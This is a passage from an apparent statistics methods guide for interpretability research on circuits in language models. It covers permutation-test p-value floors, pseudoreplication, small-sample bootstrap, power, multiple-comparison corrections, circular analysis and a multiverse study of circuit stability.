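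The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the final-answer heads. To test the difference, Zhao and colleagues pooled the layers of these 23 heads and shuffled the role labels, keeping the group sizes at 14 and nine. The two-sided p-value was 0.016. Their formula doesn't add 1 to the count, but this hardly matters for a p-value of that size unless they drew very few shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, adding 1 would change 0.016 to 0.017.

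The result covers only the heads with a clear preference and leaves out the 31 heads, more than half of the total, that contribute to both targets. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe a systematic shift in depth, not a clean separation. The test also treats each head's role as fixed, although another sample of 100 cases could move some heads into or out of a group. The median for the nine final-answer heads is the layer of the fifth head in order of depth, so a few changes could shift it noticeably. Resampling the cases, reassigning the roles each time and recomputing the medians would give an interval for the eight-layer difference.

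Zhao and colleagues also measured the two effects on different prompts. They used a question about the first fact alone for the effect on the bridge entity, and the full question for the effect on the final answer. A bridge head is therefore one that matters more for the one-step question than for the full question. The depth difference is consistent with the model finding the bridge entity first and the answer later, but it doesn't establish that the bridge heads find the bridge entity when the model answers the full question.

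### Depth curves across models

To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers can use relative depth, which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Li and Subramani plotted cumulative depth curves for the component and neuron circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found in five models on six tasks. In almost all 30 combinations of model and task, EAP-IG's component circuits lay earliest and RelP's component circuits lay latest. EAP-IG's neuron circuits lay earlier than its component circuits in only three combinations.

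The 30 combinations are not independent, because the Gemma and Llama pairs each consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and two of the tasks are the easy and hard parts of one science exam. Their agreement is still useful evidence that the discovery method affects depth, because the comparison holds the model and task fixed. To get a p-value within one model and task, one could swap the method labels of the circuits within each prompt and recompute the largest gap between the curves.

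Similar curves can also result from the kind of component a circuit contains. The EAP-IG component circuits in the two Gemma models were on average 0.15 and 0.11 away from an even spread over the layers, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 for those in the Llama and Qwen models. The Gemma circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of those, one in each layer. A circuit that contains 20 to 24 of them will be spread almost evenly, whatever the task. Plotting the attention heads separately would show whether the tasks also use heads at similar depths.

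### Showing that two distributions are equal

A non-significant test doesn't show that two circuits have the same layer distribution. Suppose two ten-head circuits have 5, 3, 2 and 3, 3, 4 heads in the early, middle and late bands. The chi-square test gives p = 0.56, although the late band holds 20% of one circuit and 40% of the other. Newcombe's method for small samples gives a 95% interval of about −19 to 52 percentage points for this 20-point difference. So the data are compatible with equal shares and with a very large difference.

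To support a claim of equality, the researcher should decide in advance the largest difference that would still count as practically equal, called the equivalence margin. This might be ten percentage points in every band. The circuits then pass at the 5% level if, in each band, the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10 points. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5% each, one for each end of the margin.

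Showing equivalence within ten points takes far more elements than most head circuits have. For a band that holds a third of each circuit, the interval fits inside that margin only with at least 120 independent elements per circuit, even if the observed shares are identical. With a design effect of 2.2, the number rises to about 265. Li and Subramani's component circuits typically contained tens of heads and MLP blocks at their main settings, while their neuron circuits contained hundreds to thousands of neurons. Equivalence within ten points is therefore realistic for neurons but usually not for components. For small circuits, an interval for the difference in mean depth, obtained by resampling whole prompts, is more informative. Readers can then judge whether it excludes differences they care about.

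Circuits with identical layer distributions may share no components. Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 small each have one head in every layer from 1 to 10. Both χ² and V are 0, but if each head is chosen at random from the 12 in its layer, the chance that the circuits share no heads is (11/12)¹⁰, or 42%. Different distributions do limit the overlap. In the addition and grammar table, the circuits can share at most 10 features in the early band, 15 in the middle and 5 in the late one. That is 30 of each circuit's 40 features, so their Jaccard index cannot exceed 0.60.

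## What can a study with few prompts, categories or runs show?

The sample size for a claim is the number of independent units of the kind the claim is about, such as prompts, categories, training runs or models. A researcher who extracts 3,000 features from six addition prompts has a sample of six for a claim about addition prompts in general. The features describe those six prompts in detail, but whether the claim holds for other addition prompts depends on how much such prompts differ from one another.

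### Counting the same evidence many times

Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named the error in 1984, but it is just as easy to make in computer experiments. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million, when the run is one experimental unit observed a million times. Krishnamachari advises finding the level at which the experiment independently redraws its conditions, reducing each unit at that level to one number, and analysing those numbers.

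The design effect from the previous section shows how little the extra observations add. With n prompts, m features per prompt and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the features carry as much information about an average as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is only 0.1. Six prompts with 500 features each are then worth about 59 independent features. Ten times as many features from the same prompts raise this to 60, which is also the limit (n/ρ). Twelve prompts with 250 features each are worth 116, although the total is still 3,000. Even the figure of 59 is optimistic, because the researcher has to estimate ρ from six prompts.

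*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately commits the error to show its effect. The paper compares a classification score under two penalty settings. Its original plan gave 90 pairs of scores but counted each trained run twice, once for each way of selecting a model from it. The paper estimates that this plan overstated the sample size about tenfold. The difference was significant with 90 pairs, but not when the analysis used independent units.

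Models can also be dependent, because developers release them in families. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests whether interpretability metrics predict how well 21 models transfer between languages. One metric, ANC, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with transfer, with p below 0.001 in a test that assumes the models are independent. Shuffling transfer scores only within families raised p to 0.405, so the correlation may come mostly from differences between a few families. Within-family shuffling has less power, but another metric still reached p = 0.014, so the test could detect an association.

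Seeds control different things in different studies, so the word "seed" does not identify the unit of analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuit stability, the seed selects the prompts, so differences between seeds measure variation among prompt samples. The study covers one model and one task and makes no claim about larger models. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), each seed draws a new set of random deletion masks for the discovery method. The paper ran the method 40 times for each of 100 image classes and compared every pair of runs within a class, which gives 780 pairs per class. The mean overlap is 0.973 ± 0.0015. The reported overlaps all lie above 0.95, so treating all 78,000 pairs as independent would have given a margin below 0.0002. The published margin is what one would expect if the classes were the units, which is the sensible choice.

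### The smallest p-value a design allows

The label-shuffling test compared four circuits with four others, which allows only 35 distinct partitions, so its p-value could not fall below 1/35. With n circuits in each of two categories, there are C(2n, n)/2 partitions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/C(2n, n).

| Circuits in each of two categories | Distinct partitions | Smallest possible p-value |
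|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |
| 13 | 5,200,300 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

With two categories of three circuits each, a permutation test cannot give p < 0.05, however large the effect. Adding a third category of three circuits raises the number of partitions to 280, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.004.

Paired designs have a similar limit. If a researcher compares two methods on the same n seeds, the permutation test flips the signs of the differences in every combination, which gives 2ⁿ patterns. Reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result in the other direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five seeds and 0.031 for six. *EEG Evidence Reveals Zolpidem-Related Alterations and Prognostic Value in Disorders of Consciousness* had only 16 sign patterns for its comparisons within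 patient subgroups and reports that their p-values could not reach 0.05. It gives the minimum as 1/17, or 0.059, but for a two-sided test on four pairs the minimum is 2/16, or 0.125.

Pooling results across datasets can lower the smallest possible p-value, but it changes the claim being tested. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) compares network architectures using three seeds on each of five datasets. With three pairs from one dataset, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.25. The study pools all 15 pairs, which lowers it to 0.00006. That is reasonable for a claim about the average effect on those five datasets. For a claim about datasets in general, the sample size is five and the smallest possible p-value is 0.063. The paper notes that pooling assumes the same effect on every dataset.

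A permutation test that draws m random shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.0001 for 9,999. Drawing more shuffles lowers this limit, but not the separate limit set by how many rearrangements the study's design allows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) draws 10,000 shuffles and reports the resulting limit. When a comparison allows few rearrangements, the paper uses the test only as support for an effect-size threshold fixed in advance.

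Both floors appear in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025), which examines which differences between variational and ordinary sparse autoencoders matter. The variational kind can add random noise before it selects features. Baker and Li trained each main configuration 13 times with different seeds, treated each run as one data point, and compared two configurations at a time by shuffling their 26 values. They chose 13 because it is the smallest number of seeds per configuration that allows a p-value below 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, the "five sigma" standard of particle physics. With 12, the floor is 7.4 × 10⁻⁷.

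The study used four million random shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above the 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ that the design allowed. Random shuffling also added some noise. For a change to the activation function, the two configurations were far apart on all four metrics, yet the results ranged from 5.03 to 5.16 sigma. These values match what the test would give if one shuffle, or none, happened to reproduce the real grouping. Listing all 5.2 million partitions would have taken little more work and removed this variation.

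Once a p-value reaches the smallest value a test can give, it no longer reflects the size of the effect. In one comparison with six seeds per configuration, Baker and Li found standardised differences (differences in means divided by the spread between seeds) of 2.9 to 8.6, all with a p-value of 0.002, so they report the differences too. Their results also vary so little between seeds that a standardised difference of 16.5 corresponds to a change in explained variance from 0.846 to 0.828. Every autoencoder in the main comparisons was trained on the same layer of the same small model, so the sample size for a claim about language models is one.

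### Bootstrap intervals with few units

Suppose five categories have mean similarities of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Resampling the categories gives a 95% percentile interval of 0.24 to 0.36 for the overall mean. The ordinary t interval, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated spread, runs from 0.20 to 0.40.

Drawing more resamples would not fix the interval, even though five categories have only 126 distinct resamples if order doesn't matter. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives two reasons the interval is too narrow. The bootstrap measures spread around the sample's own mean without the usual correction for sample size, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). It also doesn't account for the chance that a small sample has too little spread.

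For the mean of n normally distributed values, the bootstrap percentile interval extends roughly 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n) standard errors on each side. With five values, that is 1.75 standard errors. A t distribution with four degrees of freedom has 7.7% of its probability beyond that point on each side, so the interval covers the true mean about 85% of the time. Actual coverage is slightly lower because random skew in the data also shifts the ends of the interval.

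| Independent units | Width compared with the t interval | Approximate coverage of a "95%" percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |
| 40 | 96% | 94% |

Switching from a permutation test to a bootstrap therefore does not make up for a very small sample. *LigHTS*, a paper on growing cells in gels, notes that with four gels per condition p cannot be below 0.029, and that correcting for even two comparisons can push p above 0.05. It reports bootstrap intervals for those comparisons instead. For normally distributed data, a bootstrap percentile interval for the difference between two means of four would contain the true difference only about 86% of the time.

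The bootstrap fails for within-category similarity when each category has only two circuits. If the researcher resamples within categories, half of the draws contain the same circuit twice, which leaves no pair to compare, and the other half reproduce the original pair. Every usable draw from a category therefore gives the same similarity value, however much its circuits differ.

The t interval is usually better with few units. It assumes roughly normal data, which may be unrealistic for similarities close to 0 or 1, but Hesterberg found it more accurate than the percentile interval for samples of up to 34, even when the data came from a strongly skewed distribution. His expanded percentile interval uses more extreme percentiles, which for five units are the 0.1st and 99.9th. This changes the interval in the example to 0.21 to 0.39. With five units, the expanded interval still contains the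 true value less often than it should.

Krishnamachari recommends showing every value when there are 20 or fewer. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) does this when comparing two ways of transferring a network's memory on five trained models. One method had the lower mean error but did better on only three of the five models. A t interval for the difference included zero, and a test over all 32 sign patterns gave p = 0.75. In another of the paper's experiments, one seed accounted for 95.7% of one method's summed error, which a mean and an interval alone would not have shown.

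### How many runs are enough?

Power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. It increases with the size of the effect and the number of independent units, and decreases with the spread between units. Researchers often aim for 80%.

For a paired comparison at the 5% level, Krishnamachari gives the approximation

n ≈ 8 × (s/Δ)²

where Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences in a pilot study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether addition circuits overlap more with subtraction circuits than with grammar circuits. Each prompt set gives one difference between the two overlaps. If s is 0.08 and Δ is 0.05, the study needs about 21 prompt sets. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 82.

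The formula also gives about 200 seeds when Δ is 0.2 standard deviations. Krishnamachari's power chart shows nearly 80, which seems to be a mistake, since 80 seeds would give only about 43% power.

A pilot study gives an imprecise estimate of the spread. If the standard deviation of 0.08 came from ten prompt sets, its 95% interval would run from about 0.055 to 0.146, and the required number of prompt sets would range from 10 to 68. Planning for a standard deviation above the pilot estimate is safer.

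The formula can be badly wrong for a permutation test on a small sample. Suppose a study compares four addition circuits with four subtraction circuits, using one score per circuit. For two separate groups, the formula doubles the number needed per group, so four circuits in each should give 80% power when the means are two standard deviations apart. But the permutation test can reach p < 0.05 only if every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. For normally distributed scores, this happens 49% of the time when the means are two standard deviations apart, and 14% of the time when they are one standard deviation apart.

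Simulation avoids this problem and also works for the within-between gap, where pairs of circuits depend on each other. It requires a pilot with many prompts and a score for every edge on each prompt:

1. Draw a set of prompts for each planned circuit, average their edge scores, and select a circuit with the usual cutoff.
2. Run the full label-shuffling test on the simulated circuits.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times. The proportion of simulations with p < 0.05 is the estimated power.
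4. Repeat with different numbers of circuits per category.

The researcher can simulate a weaker effect by drawing some of each category's prompts from the other category. Drawing half from each removes the effect, so no more than about 5% of those simulations should be significant. The pilot should have many more prompts than each simulated circuit uses, because otherwise the circuits will share prompts and look more alike than circuits from new prompts would.

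Drawing edges at random would be simpler but unrealistic. When Méloux and colleagues varied the discovery settings in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 125 circuits, and some of those appeared in more than half of the circuits. Edges may also enter or leave a circuit together, and averaging real prompt scores preserves this dependence.

### Why significant results from weak studies are too large

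A weak study gets a significant result only when its estimate happens to be large. Suppose the true within-between gap is 0.04 and the standard error is also 0.04. The estimate has to be about 0.08, twice the true value, to reach p < 0.05, and the estimates that reach it average about 0.10.

| True effect divided by its standard error | Power | Average significant estimate divided by the true effect |
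|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 1.6 | 35% | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 52% | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 |

These figures assume normally distributed estimates and ignore their sign. The study would need almost eight times as many independent units to raise its power from 17% to 80%.

If researchers mainly publish significant results, small studies will tend to report stronger effects than large ones. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) investigated this pattern in attempts to diagnose depression from brain scans. It drew samples of different sizes from one large dataset to imitate separate studies, and concluded that small test sets could explain many of the highly optimistic published results. The paper studied prediction accuracy, but publishing mainly significant results would also exaggerate similarities between circuits.

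Low power also makes failed replications hard to interpret. *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering* (2020) points out that two studies of a real effect, each with 35% power, will both be significant only 12% of the time. Comparing their estimates and intervals is more useful than counting how many were significant. A researcher planning a follow-up should not base its size on a significant estimate from a small study, because the new study would probably be too small.

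### What adds information

| What the researcher adds | What it improves | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | Precision for claims about such prompts | Uncertainty about other categories and models |
| Categories | Precision for claims about categories of that kind | Uncertainty about other models |
| Training runs | Precision for claims about retrained models | Uncertainty about other architectures and data |
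| Features per prompt | Precision of each prompt's own result | Number of prompts |
| Pairs of the same circuits | Use of the circuits already extracted | Number of circuits |
| Shuffles or resamples | Numerical accuracy of the p-value or interval | Amount of data |

Extra shuffles still help up to a point. Hesterberg calculates that it takes about 15,000 shuffles to have a 95% chance of estimating a true p-value of 0.025 as between 0.0225 and 0.0275. Beyond that, collecting new data is more useful.

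Evaluation questions, like features, do not add independent runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, treats each training seed as one unit and notes that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent seeds. The questions only make each run's score more precise.

Random control circuits need repeated draws too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads as a control and originally reported a single draw. Eight more draws showed that the first was representative in OLMo 1B, where the results had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. In Pythia 1B, the control's apparent effect came mostly from which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and one otherwise. But a single draw can't show how much the control varies, so using several every time would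 be safer. Extra draws improve the estimate of the control's effect but don't add models or prompts.

When compute limits the number of circuits, the best way to divide them among categories and prompts depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher can extract 60 circuits and gives each a score, such as its overlap with a reference circuit. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 0.10 both between categories and between prompts in the same category. With six categories and ten prompts in each, the standard error for a claim about categories in general is 0.043. With 20 categories and three prompts in each, it falls to 0.026. If the claim is only about the original six categories, ten prompts in each is the better design, because the extra categories don't help.

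## How do repeated tests and analysis choices change the result?

Five task categories form ten pairs, so testing every pair for a difference in circuits takes ten tests. If no categories differ and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests are not independent, because each category appears in four of them. But even with normally distributed statistics and a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them, the chance is still about 25%.

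### Correcting for several tests

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the ten pairs needs p below 0.005. This limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. With only four circuits per category, no pair can pass, because a pairwise label-shuffling test cannot give a p-value below 1/35. The researcher would need at least six circuits in each category.

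The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. For m tests and a rate of 5%:

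1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value of rank i a limit of 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Call that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant.

Here are five p-values with their limits under each method:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
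| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One result is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The third-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but it is still significant because the fourth-smallest is below its limit.

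*Bon-EV*, a paper on a related correction, notes that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent and positively correlated tests. Gaps that share circuits are probably positively correlated. A version of the procedure that allows any kind of dependence divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.28 for five tests. With these lower limits, only the smallest p-value in the example is significant.

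Bonferroni or Holm makes sense when a paper's main claim rests on one or two pairs of tasks. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for screening hundreds of pairs for follow-up work, where a few false leads do little harm. With any of these methods, m has to include tests the researcher ran but didn't report.

### The maximum statistic

Bonferroni ignores the dependence between tests, while a permutation test can measure it. Brain-imaging researchers test thousands of locations at once and have long used this approach, which *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) introduces with examples. For circuits it works as follows:

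1. Compute the within-between gap for each pair of categories.
2. Shuffle the category labels among all the circuits, recompute every gap, and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For each real gap, count the shuffles whose largest gap is at least as big, and turn the count into a p-value as before.

At least one gap exceeds a given value exactly when the largest gap does, so the distribution of the largest gap across shuffles gives the chance of one or more false positives. Each shuffle has to move whole circuits so that gaps that depend on the same circuits remain correlated. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a method for brain scans, shuffles complete images for the same reason.

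The maximum-statistic method improves more on Bonferroni when the statistics are more strongly correlated. For ten normally distributed statistics, the Bonferroni threshold for each p-value is 0.005. The maximum-statistic threshold is about 0.007 if every correlation is 0.5, and about 0.019 if every correlation is 0.9.

Shuffling all the circuits together can also help when each category has few circuits. Suppose each of five categories has four circuits, with a Jaccard index of 0.30 inside every category and 0.20 between categories. Each pair of categories has a gap of 0.10 and a p-value of 1/35 when tested separately, so no pair is significant after Bonferroni correction. There are about 2.5 billion ways to divide all 20 circuits into five groups of four, and about 57,000 of them give at least one pair a gap of 0.10 or more, so the corrected p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

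This shuffle assumes that all five categories are exchangeable, so a low p-value is stronger evidence that some categories differ than that a particular pair does. If one category's circuits are very unusual, mixing them with the others can produce the wrong null distribution for the remaining pairs. *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* describes a similar problem in genetics, where a combination of variants can look significant only because one of them has a strong effect alone.

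When the statistics have different spreads, the maximum in each shuffle usually comes from the one with the widest spread. The Westfall–Young method avoids this by converting each statistic to a p-value within every shuffle and recording the smallest p-value. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing nucleotide sequences, reports this correction alongside Benjamini–Hochberg.

### Choosing the comparison after seeing the overlap

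These corrections need a list of the tests. Often there is no list, because the researcher adjusts the analysis until the overlap looks clear and then runs a single test. The ten-component example from the first section shows how much this can matter. Under the uniform null, the p-value for its two rankings depends heavily on the cutoff K:

| K | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
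| Components shared | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| p-value | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.022 | 1 |

If one ranking were completely random, at least one cutoff would give a p-value of 0.022 or lower in 6.2% of all possible orderings, so the p-value after accounting for the choice of the best cutoff is 0.062. A researcher who reported only K = 8, where the uncorrected p-value is 0.022, could claim significant overlap. A Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.022 by the nine cutoffs from 1 to 9 and gives 0.20. This is too strict because neighbouring cutoffs use mostly the same components.

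Selecting "shared" components and then testing them on the same data can distort the result far more. Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 components on two tasks, and every score is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 50 components with the highest combined scores will average about 1.46 on each task, more than 13 standard errors above zero. On new prompts, their average would be close to zero.

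In neuroscience, double dipping means using the same data to select what to analyze and then to analyze it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warns that this distorts both the effect size and the test unless the selection and the analysis are inherently independent. In a simulation by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a brain region selected for its difference between conditions A and D also showed a difference between A and B with p < 0.01, although the simulated A–B difference was zero. Defining the region with independent data removed the distortion.

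Layer bands raise the same problem as time windows in recordings of brain activity. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, point out that fitting the window to the data lets researchers adapt to differences between experiments and find effects outside the usual window. They examine picking the window from an average over all conditions. The equivalent for circuits would be to choose K or the bands from all the circuits together, without looking at their categories. In a label-shuffling test that choice is the same in every shuffle, so it cannot bias the p-value.

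### Keeping selection out of the test

The simplest remedy is to use held-out prompts. The researcher chooses K, the bands or the shared features using half of the prompts, extracts new circuits from the other half, and runs one test on those circuits. This leaves only half the data for the test. Anything the two halves share, such as a sentence template, can still affect the result, so it is better to hold out whole templates.

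If prompts are scarce, the researcher can use all the data for both selection and testing by repeating the selection inside every shuffle, as in the calculation that raised the p-value from 0.022 to 0.062. The test is still valid because the p-value then accounts for the whole procedure, including the search. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues more generally that reusing data does not always invalidate a test. The researcher must be able to write the search as code, because an informal look at a few heatmaps is hard to repeat for 10,000 shuffles.

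Plotting the overlap at every K shows whether the conclusion depends on the cutoff. Wu and colleagues plot the pairwise Jaccard index against the number of edges, with a second curve for the circuits' unfaithfulness to the full model. Li and Subramani show that the mean overlap between neuron circuits for different tasks is at most 0.12 at every cutoff they tried, so their choice of cutoff does not explain the low overlap. Such a plot also needs the chance index at each K. To get a single p-value, the researcher can test the excess over chance, averaged across the whole curve, or use a rank correlation, which needs no cutoff. In the ten-component example, the rank correlation has a one-sided p-value of about 0.04.

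Fixing the analysis plan in advance removes the choice. The plan should name the discovery method, cutoff, rule for ties, similarity measure, null model and comparisons to be tested, and it should be dated before the main run. Pilot data can inform the plan as long as the final test doesn't reuse them. It is fairly harmless to choose each circuit's size later, based on how well that circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Under the uniform null, this doesn't favour high overlap because the choice doesn't depend on the other circuit.

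### One task under 15,840 specifications

A plan commits a researcher to one reasonable analysis, but another researcher might have planned a different one. When Méloux and colleagues varied the discovery settings for the Greater-Than task, only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the 330 resulting circuits.

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint dated 12 August 2026, takes this much further with a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of a set of defensible choices. Because the EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file the same account of one circuit. The analysis uses GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task.

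The choices include the discovery objective, how to ablate edges, how to corrupt prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the seed. Every option comes from a published implementation. The plan called for 18,480 specifications (combinations of choices), but one of the seven objectives crashed in every run, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold rule for 8,279 of those, and the remaining 7,561 each yielded a circuit and a claim about it. These 7,561 do not represent the options evenly, because one metric lost 0.3% of its specifications and another lost 78%.

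The mean Jaccard index over all 28.6 million pairs of specifications was 0.140, and the median was 0.04. Mahale compares the mean with 0.0031, the index expected by chance for two circuits of the median size, 200 edges. The mean is about 45 times this chance value.

Both figures are hard to interpret because the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges in a graph of 32,491. Two random circuits of 10,000 edges would have an index of 0.18. Averaging the chance index over the sizes that occurred gives about 0.023, so the observed mean is closer to 6 times chance than to 45 times. Unequal sizes also lower the median. In about 47% of pairs, the index could not exceed 0.04 even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. A measure such as IoM, or a comparison at equal sizes, would better show how much the specifications disagree about the edges.

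A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a claim about which band of layers dominates and how widely the circuit spreads over the model's components. Early layers dominated in 48% of the claims, late layers in 44% and middle layers in 8%. Two randomly chosen specifications gave different claims 73% of the time, a figure Mahale calls the flip rate.

Circuit size also explains much of the split between early and late layers. The published counts imply that every circuit of 5,000 or 10,000 edges was assigned to the early layers. Among the 4,869 smaller circuits, 68% of the claims were for late layers and 19% for early ones. The choice of method still matters at a given size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored spread, the dominant band differed in 27% of pairs.

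No single choice explains the disagreement. Using the same evaluation metric throughout lowered the flip rate from 73% to 59%, more than standardising any other choice did. But the metric accounted for under 1% of the variation in log circuit size, while the combination of ablation and corruption methods accounted for 79%. Standardising the choices that most affect circuit size may therefore do little to reduce the flip rate.

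### Why the study gives no p-value across specifications

Mahale computes no p-value across the 7,561 specifications because they are a grid that the researcher designed, not a random sample of possible analyses. Such a p-value would fall if the grid had ten seeds instead of five, although the evidence would hardly change. The specifications also overlap heavily and contain only 3,218 distinct circuits.

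The bootstrap intervals come from resampling specifications instead of pairs, because each specification appears in 7,560 pairs that depend on one another. The interval for the mean index is 0.138 to 0.142. It reflects uncertainty only for this grid, and a grid with other methods could give a mean far outside it. Parekh similarly warns that the edge frequencies in *CIRCUS* apply only to the chosen family of pruning settings. The self-pair error described earlier adds only about 0.0001 to the mean when there are thousands of specifications, but it made the intervals unusable for one set of results based on groups of two to five. Mahale therefore reports those results without intervals.

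### How pooling sizes reversed the comparison with chance

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones and applied the same rule for claims. With all sizes pooled, the flip rate was 0.73 for the real circuits and 0.68 for the random ones, so the real circuits looked less stable than chance. Comparing only circuits of equal size reversed the order, with flip rates of 0.27 for the real circuits and 0.42 for the random ones.

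| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |
| All sizes pooled | 7,561 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Pairs of equal size only | 7,561 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The reversal happens because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so it always produces the same claim. Circuits of that size make up 45% of the pool, so about a fifth of the random pairs agree automatically. This lowers the pooled flip rate for random circuits without making them informative.

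Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer, but it still averages quite different results. The real circuits were more stable than random ones at sizes from 10 to 200 edges and less stable at 500 to 2,000. Just over half of the equal-size pairs are ten-edge circuits, so these largely determine the 0.27 and the 0.42. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about larger circuits, and agreement among random circuits is a poor standard for those anyway.

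Mahale had committed to the pooled comparison before the main run and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes. This prevented a convenient choice of comparison afterwards, but the pooled comparison was itself misleading. The preprint rightly reports the planned result alongside the breakdown by size.

The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had fixed a plan for a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the preprint appeared. The grid includes only methods from one software library and omits at least one defensible way of ablating edges.

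### Edge overlap in the Lean-proof study

In their study of sparse and ordinary transformers, described in the first section, Sheng and Fu trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. Four tasks used a single proof rule and five combined several. The rules stayed fixed while names and irrelevant premises varied, so differences between circuits were less likely to come from a change in the task.

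The study extracted three kinds of object from the models. The core circuit is a compact set of components that is enough to preserve the prediction. The extended support graph adds the components that read, route and write information around the core circuit. The pruning graph is the smallest tested circuit that keeps the model's loss within a set limit.

They grouped edges into bundles by features such as layer and the types of component at each end, then compared the ten highest-scoring bundles from each model. The mean Jaccard index between the ordinary model and the 75% sparse one was 0.163. Whether this exceeds chance depends on the null distribution. Drawing bundles uniformly from those that either model had selected gave an average of 0.126 and p = 0.04, while drawing them in proportion to their scores gave 0.155 and p = 0.32. A researcher who chose between these nulls after seeing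 the results could report either conclusion.

The result also depends on the choice of 75% sparsity, which Sheng and Fu fixed in advance. It is the only sparsity level at which the overlap was close to the score-weighted average. At 50% sparsity, for example, the overlap index was 0.326 and the score-weighted average was 0.186.

Raw overlap was an even poorer guide when the candidate sets were small. Repeating the extraction on one sparse model gave an index of about 0.8, but random sets drawn from the available bundles averaged 0.75 to 0.77. Two random sets of ten would overlap about that much if only 11 or 12 bundles were available. Depth had a similar effect in models before reinforcement learning. The index was about 0.14 with eight layers and 0.41 with four, but the random baselines were 0.14 and 0.39.

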